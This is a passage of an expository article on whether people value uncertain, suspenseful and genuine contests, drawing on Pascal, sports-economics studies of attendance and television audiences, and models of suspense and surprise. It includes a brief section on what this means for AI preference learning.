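# Do people value contested outcomes, and what does that mean for AI optimization?

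## What it means to value a contest rather than a win

A contested outcome is a result that more than one side could have achieved and that their efforts decided, such as the score of a football match or the result of a chess game. People who follow or play games want their own side to win, but many also seem to want the win to be in doubt and hard to earn. These wishes conflict, because a safer win is less in doubt. Economists have studied this conflict through ticket sales and television audiences, and psychologists through what players enjoy. Philosophers have asked whether overcoming difficulty is good in itself. The conflict now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI systems on what people choose and say they like.

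An early description of the tension appears in *Pensées*, where the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal imagines a man who gambles every day for a small stake. If you give him each morning the money he could win that day, on condition that he does not play, "you make him miserable". But he is bored if you make him play for nothing, which suggests that he does not play only for the amusement.

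Pascal says that the gambler would not take the money as a gift if it meant not playing, and that playing without a stake wearies him. Yet the man is happy to play for money all his life. He values the combination, winnings that he has to play for. Adding the separate values of the money and the play does not explain this, because if each is worth nothing to him alone, their sum is worth nothing too.

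Pascal adds that, to get excited, the gambler must "deceive himself by the fancy that he will be happy to win". He has to want the money while he plays, even though it would not content him. If someone at the table asked what he was after, he would say he wanted to win.

Another fragment of the *Pensées* describes spectators in much the same way. People like to watch animals fight, but they take no pleasure in seeing the victor tear at the loser. They watch to see the fight end in victory, and when it does they have had enough.

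Pascal's gambler is hypothetical. Pascal also offers another explanation, that a man plays so he can brag to his friends the next day that he played better than someone else. This would explain why a man paid to stay away is miserable, since he has nothing to brag about. It explains less well why a man who plays for nothing is bored, since he can still beat people. A larger difficulty is that the man who stays away loses several things at once, and the story does not show which he misses: the doubt about the result, the turn of each card, the use of his skill, or an opponent who is trying to beat him.

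### Five things a person may value

| What a person may value | What it is | A case with little or nothing of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning | One's own side gets the result | The other team's bus breaks down and the league awards the points |
| Outcome uncertainty | How hard the result is to predict beforehand | Someone tosses a coin and covers it until next week, and nobody has bet on it |
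| Suspense | How much a viewer expects beliefs about the result to move in the next moment | A scripted wrestling bout, for a viewer who has no favourite and has not read the script |
| Difficulty | How likely an attempt is to fail, or how much effort and skill success takes | A strong climber, alone, on a long and exhausting route that she is certain to finish |
| Genuineness | The sides really try to win, and their efforts settle the result | An honest chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner |

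A fair coin toss is as uncertain as any event with two possible results can be. The economists Humphreys and Zhou (2014), in *The Louis-Schmelling Paradox and the League Standing Effect Reconsidered*, measure a game's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the home team wins. This peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when either side is sure to win. But nobody puts effort into a coin toss, and few people would pay to watch one. Gordon (2020), in *Competitive Balance in the Free Agent Era*, a statistical history of baseball, doubts that anyone would be much interested in a league so even that every game amounts to a coin flip. He thinks a sport does best with clear favourites and with underdogs who have a fighting chance. This is his opinion rather than a finding, but it suggests that people who praise uncertainty may not want the maximum.

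Suspense is the only item in the table that depends on another. It requires some outcome uncertainty, because a viewer who is sure of the result does not expect to change her mind about it. Outcome uncertainty can exist without suspense. For example, the covered coin is uncertain all week, but there is no suspense until somebody reaches for it. Uncertainty also depends on who is looking, as in the scripted bout, where the writers know the winner and the audience does not.

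Something can be difficult because it takes effort and skill, or because an attempt at it is likely to fail. The climb is difficult in the first sense, although the climber will not fail, while winning the lottery is difficult only in the second. A high chance of failure also differs from uncertainty. The outcome is most uncertain when an attempt succeeds half the time. If it succeeds only one time in a hundred, failure is far more likely, but the outcome is much easier to predict.

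Genuineness is easy to overlook because most contests have it. Boxing in the 1930s and 1940s often lacked it, since fighters sometimes lost on purpose. A 1941 newspaper article, "Punch with Him", attributed sports writers' excitement about the American heavyweight Joe Louis partly to his early run of knockouts having been "honestly come by". White boxers would hardly ever agree to lose to a Black opponent, so Louis had to win his fights genuinely. His record of knockouts would have looked much the same if his opponents had been acting.

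One of Louis's fights also shows that a genuine contest can have very little uncertainty. When he defended his title against Al McCoy in Boston in 1940, the odds were 20 to 1 in his favour, a probability of about 95 percent, so p(1 − p) was roughly 0.045. According to *Sports Illustrated*'s *Scorecard* (1961), which credited Louis's drawing power, 13,325 people came to a hall that held 14,000. Some may have come to see him win, and others because heavyweight title fights were rare in Boston. The attendance figure doesn't show how many came for each reason, but doubt about the winner is very unlikely to have been the main draw. The outcome was still contested, though only barely, because McCoy could have won and nobody had fixed the fight.

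### Where the empirical question began

Economists came to the question through a dispute about wages. In 1879 the owners of baseball's National League agreed that each club could keep five named players for the following season. Gordon recounts that the owners openly said they wanted to hold salaries down. The rule grew into the reserve clause, which bound every professional player to the club that held his contract. Over the decades, the owners' justification changed.

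Simon Rottenberg (1956), in *The Baseball Players' Labor Market*, described the most common defence of baseball's reserve clause, which was that without it rich clubs would buy all the good players, results would become predictable, and the public would stop paying to get in. Sanderson and Siegfried (2006), in *Simon Rottenberg and Baseball, Then and Now*, call his paper the first professional journal article in sports economics. Fort (2005), in *The Golden Anniversary of "The Baseball Players' Labor Market"*, traces to it what economists now call the uncertainty of outcome hypothesis, which holds that, other things equal, demand for a contest rises with the uncertainty of its outcome.

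The hypothesis entered economics as the last step in an argument that club owners made about their players, and Rottenberg disputed a different step. He argued that a free market would spread players about as evenly as the reserve clause did, because a rich club gains less from each extra star and needs competitive opponents to make money. His argument relies on the public's taste for competition as much as the owners' did.

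Later events fit his argument about the reserve clause. A system with free agency replaced it after 1975, and Gordon finds that the share of teams that were extremely good or bad was more than twice as large in 1901–60 as in the years since. Most of this improvement in balance began around 1960, before free agency, so free agency did not cause it. This evidence doesn't show whether spectators care about balance. The field's founding papers offered almost no data on that question or any other, a weakness García (2019) notes in his history of the field in *Deporte y economía*.

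García also points to an older statement of the idea in an unsigned 1953 *Yale Law Journal* article that many scholars attribute to Peter Craig. According to the article, a game's appeal depends on its uncertainty and its dramatic value, which later economists often treated as one thing. Children seem to understand something similar. Siegfried observes in *Sports Player Drafts and Reserve Systems* that they take turns picking sides to make the match even enough to interest the players, although there is no paying audience.

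The other founding text is Walter Neale's *The Peculiar Economics of Professional Sports* (1964), which opens with the "Louis-Schmelling paradox" (Neale's misspelling of the German heavyweight Max Schmeling). An ordinary firm would like its competitors to disappear, but a champion boxer needs strong opponents to earn well, because without opponents he has no fight to sell. Rascher and Schwarz, in *Competitive Balance in Sports*, contrast Coca-Cola, which may wish that Pepsi would vanish, with the New York Yankees, who make more money when the teams they play are good.

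A fight needs two boxers, but whether the public wants them evenly matched is a separate question, and the fights between Louis and Schmeling offer mixed evidence. American Heritage's *America's Great Black Hope* opens with a man's memory of betting at his boarding school before their first fight, in 1936, when the odds favored Louis eight to one. Schmeling knocked him out. People therefore had good reason to doubt who would win the 1938 rematch, which fits Neale's argument. But American Heritage's *Most Underrated Sports Moment* also describes pickets outside Yankee Stadium and a crowd that saw the fight, which lasted 124 seconds, as Nazi Germany against American democracy. People had bought tickets to a grudge match as war approached, so it is hard to say how much of the price was for uncertainty about the result.

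Even without the politics, a strong opponent at once makes the boxing better, the win harder to get, and the result less predictable. Neale's example cannot show which of these the public pays for. Humphreys and Zhou modeled baseball attendance with separate terms for quality, uncertainty and the wish for a home win, and found little support for Neale's view.

### Choosing, saying, enjoying and endorsing

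Attendance is evidence of what people choose. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. Such evidence is useful because people spend money and time on their choices. But people choose whole packages, as the crowd in Boston did, so the researcher has to guess which part they wanted.

Researchers can also ask people what they value. These stated preferences can concern a single feature of a game, such as suspense, that isn't sold separately. The University of Tuebingen's *Willingness-to-Pay for suspense in sports* (2015) describes a study by Georgios Nalbantis, Tim Pawlowski and Dennis Coates that related what fans would pay for a ticket to how suspenseful they perceived the game to be. Willingness to pay rose with perceived balance, at least up to high levels of balance. Fans' own perceptions matter here because a match that looks one-sided to a bookmaker may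 not look one-sided to them. Still, people can be wrong about what they value, like Pascal's gambler, who would say he wants the winnings.

*Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a theoretical paper on video games, distinguishes the uncertainty that one can calculate from the state of a game from "felt uncertainty", the player's conscious experience of not knowing, so a researcher can know the odds without knowing how uncertain the player feels. The paper also raises a puzzle that resembles Pascal's. If people play because they enjoy succeeding, they ought to prefer games in which success is certain, yet game designers nearly all believe that the best match gives each side an even chance. Players' preferences don't fit either view neatly, since some like "Idle" games, which present no apparent challenge, and others like "Soulslike" games, in which even skilled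 players fail repeatedly.

Finally, a person's endorsed value is what they would, on reflection, want to count. Pascal argues that if gamblers and hunters thought the matter through, they would say that they wanted an absorbing occupation to keep their minds off themselves, and their critics would have no reply. In his view, they never give this answer because they don't know that the hunt matters to them more than the hare.

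Pascal disapproved of the chase. He thought that people hunt hares and play cards to avoid thinking about death, and that true happiness lies in rest. Diversion consoles us, in his view, but it is the greatest of our miseries because it keeps us from looking for a better remedy. A gambler who came to agree with him might keep playing and enjoying it while wishing he didn't. Another gambler might reflect just as hard and decide that a well-fought game is one of the better things in life. The two could still buy the same number of tickets and give the same enjoyment ratings.

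### The problem for a system that learns what people want

A reward function is a rule that scores an AI system's results or behaviour, and developers train the system to maximize that score. For a chess program, the rule can be as simple as one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. Training pushes the program towards whatever scores highest, even when the score leaves out something its designers cared about.

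For most human purposes, nobody knows how to write such a rule by hand. In preference learning, developers instead collect people's choices, comparisons or ratings and train a system on them to predict and provide what people prefer.

A system that learns that people want to win, and then guarantees the win, may destroy what they wanted. Suppose a system of this kind learns from Pascal's gambler, who plays every day, is pleased when he wins and annoyed when he loses, and says that he wants to win. The system could easily infer that he values winning and send him the money each morning, but Pascal says that this would make him unhappy if he had to give up playing. It could instead let him play for his usual stake while making sure that he always wins, a case that Pascal did not consider. The gambler would then have both the play and the prize, but he would presumably be bored within a week.

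It is also unclear what the system should have learned instead. If the gambler likes uncertainty, coin tosses for money would satisfy him. If he likes suspense, the system could secretly script his evenings, with narrow escapes and occasional losses. He might go to the table as eagerly as before and report that he had never enjoyed himself more, but neither his eagerness nor his report would show whether he would mind finding out that the evenings were scripted.

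## Whether spectators prefer matches that are hard to predict

The uncertainty of outcome hypothesis says that spectators prefer matches that are hard to predict. Economists have tested it for decades using ticket sales, estimates of broadcast audiences, and the odds that bookmakers publish before nearly every professional match, but they still don't agree on whether it is true.

### How the test works

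The usual test is whether attendance is higher when the betting odds are closer. Researchers first turn the odds into probabilities. Suppose a £1 bet returns £2.00 if the home team wins, £3.40 if the match is a draw and £3.80 if the visitors win. One divided by each of these numbers gives 0.50, 0.29 and 0.26. These add up to about 1.06 rather than 1 because the bookmaker builds in a profit. The researcher therefore divides each by the total, which gives a home-win probability of about 0.47.

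Betting odds already reflect injuries, recent form and home advantage, which are hard to measure separately. But Van der Burg (2023) points out in the review *Competitive balance and demand for European men's football* that two early English studies relied on a type of fixed odds that later work showed to be biased.

The next step is a regression, which estimates how attendance changes with one factor while holding others fixed. Buraimo, Farnell and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome uncertainty and the demand for women's football*, use a common form:

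log(attendance) = b₀ + b₁p + b₂p² + controls

Here p is the home-win probability. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, attendance peaks at p = −b₁/(2b₂). Economists usually count this pattern as support for the hypothesis, even when the peak is well above one half. If the signs are reversed, attendance is lowest somewhere in the middle. Coates, Humphreys and Zhou (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences, Loss Aversion, and Live Game Attendance*, attribute this second pattern to loss aversion. A curve that rises throughout suggests that spectators prefer home wins.

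For a given home team, a higher p means a weaker opponent. If few people come to see a near-certain home win, they may be missing the famous players rather than the doubt about the result. Researchers therefore control for both teams' quality. They also control for the weather, the day of the week and the distance visiting fans travel.

Sold-out stadiums cause a different problem, because attendance no longer measures how many people wanted tickets. Nalbantis (2017), in *Perceived game uncertainty and suspense*, lists the nine matches in one round of the 2014–15 season in the Bundesliga, Germany's top men's league. Five of them filled the stadium, although the home team's chance of winning ranged from 28 to 70 percent and demand may have been higher for some of these matches than for others. Statisticians can treat a full stadium as a lower limit on demand, but they then have to make assumptions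 about the people who couldn't get in. Women's football mostly avoids the problem, because the average crowd in the matches that Buraimo and colleagues studied filled less than a quarter of the stadium.

### Stadium crowds

*Contest Outcome Uncertainty and Fan Decisions* (Collins and Humphreys, 2022), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Sports Economics*, covers the largest number of results, with more than 500 regressions from 97 papers. The results lean slightly towards loss aversion, but there is no consensus. Neither the sport nor the choice of uncertainty measure explains why studies disagree. Because one paper can contribute many regressions that use the same matches, the results are far from independent. Collins and Humphreys also note that much of the evidence comes from simple regressions, and they ask for methods better suited to finding causes.

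Individual studies often give much clearer answers than the research as a whole. Buraimo and Simmons's *Do Sports Fans Really Value Uncertainty of Outcome?* (2008) found that English Premier League crowds shrink as uncertainty rises, after allowing for full stadiums. Demand was lowest at a home-win probability of 0.35, near the league average of 0.45. Buraimo and Simmons attribute this to home supporters, who make up most of the crowd and would rather watch their team beat a much weaker side than watch a close match.

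The evidence from ice hockey is similar. *Game Attendance and Outcome Uncertainty in the National Hockey League* (Coates and Humphreys, 2012) analysed 6,054 regular-season games over five seasons. More people attended when the home team was expected to win and, controlling for that expectation, fewer attended when the game was expected to be close.

In American major league baseball, by contrast, Knowles and colleagues (1992) and Rascher (1999) found that demand peaks when the home team's chance of winning is between 0.6 and 0.7. Rascher and Solmes (2007) found a similar pattern in basketball. Van der Burg interprets this as a compromise between wanting the home team to win and wanting some doubt about the result.

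Suppose a fan wants both a home win and an uncertain game, and values a game at ap + bp(1 − p), where p is the home team's chance of winning, a is the weight on a home win and b is the weight on uncertainty. The value is highest at p = 1/2 + a/(2b). A peak at 0.65 would then mean that a is three-tenths of b, so the fan would put a good deal of weight on uncertainty. But the peak doesn't prove that fans think this way. When p is above 0.7, the visitors are usually poor, so if the controls for quality are imperfect, the peak might reflect fans staying home because they want to see good baseball.

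Van der Burg also thinks that economists have misread the valleys. A curve with only p and p² in it can turn once, so it can show a hill or a valley but never both. Van der Burg suggests that the true curve may turn three times:

- When the home team has almost no chance, some people come to see the famous visitors. A slightly better chance brings in more, because an upset becomes possible.
- As the teams become more equal, the visitors are less famous and a win over them is less of an upset, so demand falls.
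- Past some point the growing chance of a home win brings people back.
- Finally the result becomes so predictable that demand falls again.

Fitting a U-shaped curve to this pattern would capture the dip in the middle but miss the fall at the far end, where uncertainty is lowest. The objection to the method is sound, but the theory itself is harder to assess because it is flexible enough to fit most results, and Van der Burg claims only that it is "not fully implausible".

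One way to find out is to fit a more flexible curve, as Buraimo and colleagues did with 1,875 matches played between 2016 and 2024 in the top women's leagues of England, France and Germany. With the ordinary regression on p and p², where p is the home team's probability of winning, they found no effect of match uncertainty on attendance in England or France. In Germany, estimated attendance peaked at a probability of 0.62. According to the German coefficients, a match that the home team has a 95 percent chance of winning draws about 13 percent fewer people than one at the peak, and a match that it has a 5 percent chance of winning draws about 34 percent fewer.

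They then replaced the hill with straight segments that could change slope at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In Germany, attendance rose clearly between 0 and 0.2 and didn't change significantly after that. So German fans seem to avoid matches their team is almost certain to lose, which they could do even if they didn't care for close contests. The early rise fits the start of Van der Burg's curve, but no significant dip or second peak follows.

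Other work on women's football is just as divided. Valenti and colleagues found in 2020 that uncertainty raises attendance in the women's Champions League, Europe's main club competition, but in 2024 they found evidence against the hypothesis in the English league. Nasser and Deutscher (2025), who also looked at the German league, found that fans were more inclined to attend when either team had a higher chance of winning.

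### Television audiences

Home supporters fill most of the seats in a stadium, so their wish to see their team win could hide a preference for uncertain matches. If people like uncertainty for its own sake, that preference should be easier to see in television audiences, which also include away supporters and neutrals.

Some studies fit this expectation. Buraimo and Simmons (2009) reported that television viewers in Spain like a close contest but stadium crowds do not. Cox (2018) found the same split in the Premier League. Viewers abroad are a good test case because few of them grew up supporting a local club. In *Game outcome uncertainty in the English Premier League* (2018), Schreyer, Schmidt and Torgler analysed all 571 Premier League matches shown in Germany over five seasons. They found larger audiences for less predictable matches, though the result was not consistent for men and women.

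The most direct comparison comes from American football. Nalbantis describes a study by Tainsky, Xu and Zhou (2014) that compared cities with and without a National Football League (NFL) team. Audiences in cities without a team preferred games between evenly matched sides, while uncertainty made no difference in cities with one. The sport and the broadcasts are the same in both kinds of city, so this is fairly good evidence that partisanship masks or displaces the preference for close games, though the cities may differ in other ways.

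Studies of television audiences disagree, however. Humphreys and Pérez (2019) found that Spanish league matches drew smaller television audiences when the teams were more evenly matched, which contradicts the earlier Spanish result. Wills and colleagues (2022) found no audience benefit from closer matches in Champions League broadcasts across six countries. According to Nalbantis, North American studies mostly find that uncertainty raises television audiences, while most European studies don't. The type of channel may also matter, since García and Rodríguez (2006) found support for the hypothesis on free channels but not on subscription ones.

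Viewers can also switch off during a match, so its average audience depends partly on what happens after kick-off. Minute-by-minute audience figures can capture this, unlike pre-match odds.

### Matches, seasons and eras

All these results concern uncertainty about a single match. An evenly balanced match may have no effect on the season's prizes, for example when two mid-table teams meet in the last week, while a match with a clear favourite may decide the championship. Economists therefore distinguish match uncertainty from seasonal uncertainty, which concerns who will win the title or other prizes, and from long-term uncertainty, which concerns whether the same few clubs win year after year.

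The evidence for seasonal uncertainty is stronger. Van der Burg counts 13 recent studies of European men's football, and in 11 of them demand was higher when a team was still competing for all or many of the season's prizes. These include the title, places in next year's European competitions and avoiding relegation to a lower division. The race for the title has the most consistent effect.

Eleven out of 13 is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the 11 use the same three seasons of the French league and three more use overlapping seasons of the Italian league. A team that can still win the title is usually a good team, so the analyst has to separate the appeal of the title race from the appeal of the players.

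At least one of the two negative results looks weak. Buraimo and Simmons (2015) found no effect on Premier League television audiences, but they counted a team as a contender if it trailed by no more than two points per remaining match. That includes a team 20 points behind with ten matches left, which hardly any fan would consider a contender. Scelles (2017) used a stricter measure on a later season and found larger audiences for matches that mattered to the title or to Champions League places.

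A better measure is how much one result would change a team's prospects. Buraimo and colleagues simulated the rest of each women's season 10,000 times assuming a team won its next match and 10,000 times assuming it lost. If the team took the title in 60 percent of the simulations after a win and 35 percent after a defeat, the match's significance would be the difference, 0.25. In about 72 percent of the matches they studied, the result made no difference to the home team's chance of the title.

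They found that crowds in France and Germany were larger when the match mattered to the visitors' title hopes, but that its importance to the home team's hopes had no clear effect in any of the three countries. This is odd, because if home supporters were coming for the drama of the race, one would expect their own team's position to matter at least as much. Perhaps supporters come to see the country's best teams, and the controls for quality don't fully capture that.

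*The impact of uncertainty on fan interest surrounding multiple outcomes* (Garcia-del-Barrio and Reade, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by comparing interest in the same teams before and after the champion is certain. The major European leagues have no final, so a club can secure the title before the season ends. In the top five men's leagues over 19 seasons, this happened three weeks before the end on average. The paper measures interest by Google searches, which, unlike tickets, can't sell out. The approach follows Garcia-del-Barrio and Reade's earlier paper on Formula One, *Does certainty on the winner diminish the interest in sport competitions?*, which found that interest fell once the champion was known.

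Weekly searches for a football league rise as the title race nears its end and drop sharply afterwards. Garcia-del-Barrio and Reade describe the decrease as significant, but their estimates differ a great deal between countries once they control for the number of matches, the stage of the season and the other prizes. In Spain, searches fall by 29 points on a scale where 100 is the busiest week of that league's season, and this drop is statistically clear. The fall of about 10 points in France is borderline. The falls in England, Germany and Italy are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, as is the 4-point fall for all five leagues together.

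Even the Spanish drop has two possible explanations. When a club clinches the title, the remaining matches become less important as well as less uncertain. Each may still be hard to predict, but it no longer affects who wins the title.

Evidence on long-term uncertainty is thinner, and Van der Burg found no recent studies of it. In 2016–17 Bayern Munich won its fifth German title in a row, and Nalbantis reports that total attendance in the Bundesliga was 12.7 million, down from 13.8 million in the last season that another club had won. Yet the league had just sold its next media rights for almost twice as much as the previous ones. These figures could support either side of the argument over whether dominance bores the public.

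American data give the idea little support. Mills and Fort (2014), in *League-Level Attendance and Outcome Uncertainty in U.S. Pro Sports Leagues*, tested uncertainty on all three time scales together, using decades of average attendance. In baseball, no kind of uncertainty had a statistically clear effect. In hockey, the only clear effect was that crowds were larger when the same teams stayed on top, the opposite of what the idea predicts, though Mills and Fort suspect that the league's expansion in 1967 distorted this result. Closer play-off races raised attendance in American football, and closer games raised it in basketball, though the basketball result depended on the measure. In both sports, a typical year's improvement would have increased revenue by less than 1 percent. Mills and Fort did not account for sell-outs, a serious omission in the NFL, where they are common, so the effect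 on demand could be larger than the effect on attendance.

### What fans say

Surveys support the hypothesis much more strongly than attendance data do. According to Van der Burg, every study in the review that asked fans what they value found that uncertainty has a considerable positive effect on demand.

Some of these surveys are easy to doubt. Koenigstorfer and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,404 committed fans of German and English clubs and found that those who thought their league was balanced also found it more attractive. But people who love a league may rate everything about it highly, including its balance.

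The German sports economist Tim Pawlowski asked more specific questions in a study published in 2013. He interviewed 710 people at stadiums and 493 watching football in bars. They rated the suspense of the Bundesliga from 0 to 10, then said how far it would have to fall before they lost interest or stopped watching. Pawlowski and Budzinski (2012), in *The (monetary) value of competitive balance for sport consumers*, extended the approach to Denmark and the Netherlands, and also asked how much fans would pay to increase suspense or keep it from falling. UEFA direct (2013), the magazine of European football's governing body, put the total at 1,689 fans, of whom about 70 percent said they cared about competitive balance.

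Pawlowski and Budzinski concluded that fans pay little attention to small changes in a league's balance until it falls below some threshold, at which point demand could drop sharply. This would explain why attendance studies find so little effect, since none of the three leagues had crossed the threshold. UEFA direct presented the same research as more worrying, saying that the leagues might be close to the threshold.

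Van der Burg offers a more gradual alternative, in which each further loss of uncertainty matters more than the one before. If fans have different personal tipping points, their combined demand would decline in much the same way, so the survey can't distinguish between the two ideas. In Van der Burg's example, a rise in the favourite's chance from 0.5 to 0.6 should put off fewer people than a rise from 0.7 to 0.8. But a fan who cared equally about every unit of uncertainty would behave in the same way, because the measure p(1 − p) falls by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second.

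Asking fans when they would stop watching also prompts them to name a threshold. Someone who has just rated a league's suspense at 7 may say they would stop at 3 without knowing what they would really do. None of the fans surveyed had seen their league's suspense fall to the level they named.

Women's football offers a partial test of whether predictable matches drive people away, because its leagues are already very unequal. The average margin of victory in the matches that Buraimo and colleagues studied was 2.1 goals, compared with 1.5 in the equivalent men's leagues, and many matches had an overwhelming favourite. Yet predictable matches didn't visibly reduce attendance in England or France. This is limited evidence against a general collapse in attendance, because the crowds are small and people who dislike one-sided matches may never have started going.

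Van der Burg nevertheless thinks it highly plausible that most European men's competitions are now less balanced than would be best for fans, because inequality has grown and all the studies use data from 2019 or earlier. That is a reason to collect newer data, but a weaker reason to expect a particular result, since the match-level results were so mixed when the leagues were more equal.

The word "suspense" is also a problem in the surveys. Nalbantis, Pawlowski and Coates (2017) used it in *The Fans' Perception of Competitive Balance and Its Impact on Willingness-to-Pay*, when they asked 875 VfB Stuttgart supporters about a single match for the ticket-price survey mentioned earlier. In a later study, the same three economists asked about suspense and the chance of a home win separately.

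Pawlowski, Nalbantis and Coates (2018), in *Perceived Game Uncertainty, Suspense and the Demand for Sport*, surveyed German football fans shortly before two rounds of the 2014–15 Bundesliga season. After quality checks, they had 2,415 respondents for the first round and 2,686 for the second. Respondents said which of the nine matches they would watch live on television, and rated each match's expected suspense and the likelihood of a home win from 0 to 10. Their average estimates of the likelihood of a home win had a correlation of 0.89 with the bookmakers' probabilities, so when other studies fail to find a preference for close matches, the reason is probably not that fans misjudge which matches are close.

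Each extra point in a person's suspense rating raised the odds that they planned to watch by roughly a fifth to a quarter. But people were least likely to plan to watch when they rated the chance of a home win between about 5 and 5.6 out of 10, where uncertainty is greatest, and became more likely as their rating moved away from that range in either direction.

When fans rated how suspenseful a match was, they seem to have been rating its importance and the fame of the clubs along with any doubt about the result. Bayern Munich against Borussia Dortmund got the highest rating, 8.3 in both rounds, and no other match scored above 6.1. Yet before the first of these matches, Dortmund was fifteenth in the table and Bayern had a 64 percent chance of winning. Ratings were also higher for matches between teams near the top of the table. This everyday sense of the word is also broader than suspense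 defined as how much beliefs are about to change.

The agreement among the surveys therefore depends partly on wording. Van der Burg counts this study as support because it found that perceived suspense attracts viewers, although the study's direct measure of uncertainty suggests the opposite.

Pawlowski and colleagues attribute the valley to loss aversion and say that it appears whether or not a person supports one of the teams. But about 95 percent of the answers came from people who supported neither team, and it isn't obvious what loss they would be avoiding. The estimates for home supporters suggest a valley only about half as deep, but there were so few home supporters that the difference could be due to chance. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that some people who know little about the two teams put the home team's chance at 5 and also have no plans to watch.

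Van der Burg replies to the idea that only a match's importance counts. A match can affect the title race only if its own result is in some doubt, so anyone who cares about an open season must accept some uncertainty in the matches that decide it. This is true, but the amount of doubt may be small. Van der Burg suggests measuring it by finding the chance of winning at which demand is highest. Suppose Arsenal needs eight points from its last three matches to win the English title, and the next one is at home. Demand for that match might be highest if Arsenal had a 70, 80 or 90 percent chance of winning. If it is highest at 90, Arsenal's fans want the match to matter a great deal, with very little doubt about the result.

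## Suspense and surprise while a contest unfolds

Betting odds describe a match before it starts, and a lot can change during play. In the 2011 US Open tennis semi-finals, Rafael Nadal dominated Andy Murray from the outset, while Roger Federer held several match points against Novak Djokovic and lost. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) use these matches to introduce a model of why some contests are more exciting than others. The model may also help explain why attendance studies disagree so much.

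### How beliefs move

The model follows a spectator's belief about the result, such as the probability p that the home side will win. Each point or goal moves this belief. Suspense depends on how far the belief is likely to move next, and surprise on how far it has just moved. When a contest has two possible results, the formulas are:

suspense = √E[(next p − current p)²]

surprise = |current p − previous p|

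E is the average over everything that could happen next, weighted by probability, so suspense is the standard deviation of the next belief. If there are more than two possible results, as in football, one adds the squared changes for all of them before taking the square root. A match's total suspense or surprise is the sum over all its moments.

Suppose a basketball team leads by one point, and its opponents have time for one last shot, with a 10% chance of going in. The leaders' chance of winning is 0.9, and it will become 1 if the shot misses or 0 if it goes in. Suspense before the shot is √(0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²), or 0.3, regardless of the result. Surprise will be 0.1 if the shot misses and 0.9 if it goes in.

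The square root means suspense has diminishing returns. Without it, a novel with no clues until one chapter named the murderer would score as highly as a novel with a clue in every chapter.

The model also assumes that readers' beliefs match how often things really happen. If readers are 90 percent sure that the butler did it, he has to be guilty in 90 percent of such books. This limits how often stories can reverse readers' expectations. Suppose their confidence in his guilt sometimes falls from 90 percent to 10 percent. He must be innocent in nine-tenths of those cases, but he is innocent in only a tenth of all the books, so the fall can happen in at most one book in nine. A fall followed by a recovery to 90 percent can happen in at most one in 81.

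Each book would be more surprising with a twist at the end, so a writer will be tempted to break this rule. But readers who expect a twist stop believing the clues, and their beliefs hardly move until the last page. To keep surprising them, the writer has to publish some books in which the obvious suspect did it. Ely and colleagues point out that a television channel that replays only games with comebacks has the same problem. So does a fan who records a game and asks a friend whether it is exciting enough to watch, since the answer makes it less exciting.

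This is less of a problem in sport, because a team far ahead wants to win and won't ease off to entertain the crowd. Suspense therefore depends partly on the contest being genuine, or at least on spectators thinking it is. If they expected the leaders to let the others catch up, they would learn very little from a big lead.

Honest beliefs can also move only a limited amount on average. In a contest with two possible results, the squared changes in belief add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability of one result. Humphreys and Zhou used the same quantity to measure a game's uncertainty. Uncertainty before the match therefore sets the average total of these squared changes, and the course of the match determines how they are spread out.

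### A best-of-three match

Suppose two equally good players, A and B, play a best-of-three match. A begins with a 0.5 chance of winning the match. If A wins the first game, B has to win the next two, which happens a quarter of the time, so A's chance rises to 0.75. If A loses the first game, A's chance falls to 0.25. The table shows a match in which A wins the first game.

| Stage | A's chance before | A's chance after | Suspense |
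| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game one | 0.5 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Game two | 0.75 | 1 or 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Decider, if needed | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |

A match that ends 2–0 has a total suspense of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A match that ends 2–1 has the same suspense in its first two games and another 0.5 in the decider, for a total of 1. The 2–1 match is twice as suspenseful with only one more game, even though both matches began with the same odds.

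Total surprise is also 0.5 for a 2–0 match and 1 for a 2–1 match, because each game moves the belief by the same amount whoever wins. So a fan's preference for long matches between equals doesn't show whether the fan likes suspense or surprise.

Ely and colleagues prove that no other way of revealing the result in three steps produces more surprise on average than this one. But half the matches end early, and because suspense has diminishing returns, the most suspenseful plan spreads it evenly across the three steps. A's chance of winning would first move to 0.79 or 0.21, then to 0.91 or 0.09, and finally to 1 or 0. Total suspense would be about 0.87 every time, while the ordinary match averages 0.75.

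The final stage of this ideal contest begins with one side 91 percent likely to win, so maximum suspense over a whole contest does not require a close score. One side is always ahead but could still lose. Ely and colleagues suggest that a sport could produce this pattern if the last team to score won and the goal shrank as the game went on. Such a game might be thrilling to watch, but only the last goal would count, which could annoy people who want effort to be rewarded.

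When one team is better, a longer series reveals the winner more slowly, but it also makes the better team more likely to win. If the better team wins 60 percent of games, suspense and surprise are greatest in a best-of-23 series. At 70 percent, they are greatest in a best-of-five series, and at 80 percent, in a single game.

### What audiences do during a match

*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* tested in a laboratory whether the formula for suspense describes what people feel, using a task based on the card game blackjack. The formula explained how people's suspense rose and fell, and most of the simpler rules the researchers tried did not explain it well across different versions of the game.

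Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020), in *Unscripted Drama*, tested whether people watch more when suspense is high, using nearly 50,000 minutes of television audience figures from English Premier League matches. Suspense and surprise both helped to explain audience size. So did what they call shock, the difference between the current probabilities and those before the match. If a weak team takes an early lead at a champion's ground and keeps it, surprise soon fades, but shock lasts as long as the lead does. All three still mattered when the analysis included a traditional measure of uncertainty.

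Minute-by-minute totals have a weakness, because an audience can grow for indirect reasons, such as viewers messaging their friends about a close match. *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design* (Simonov, Ursu and Zheng, 2022) avoids this problem by looking separately at people who join a broadcast and people who leave. The study covers 104 professional games of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a team shooting game, on the streaming site Twitch. The first team to win 16 rounds wins the game. The researchers estimated each team's chance of winning at any score from the results of 95,348 earlier games.

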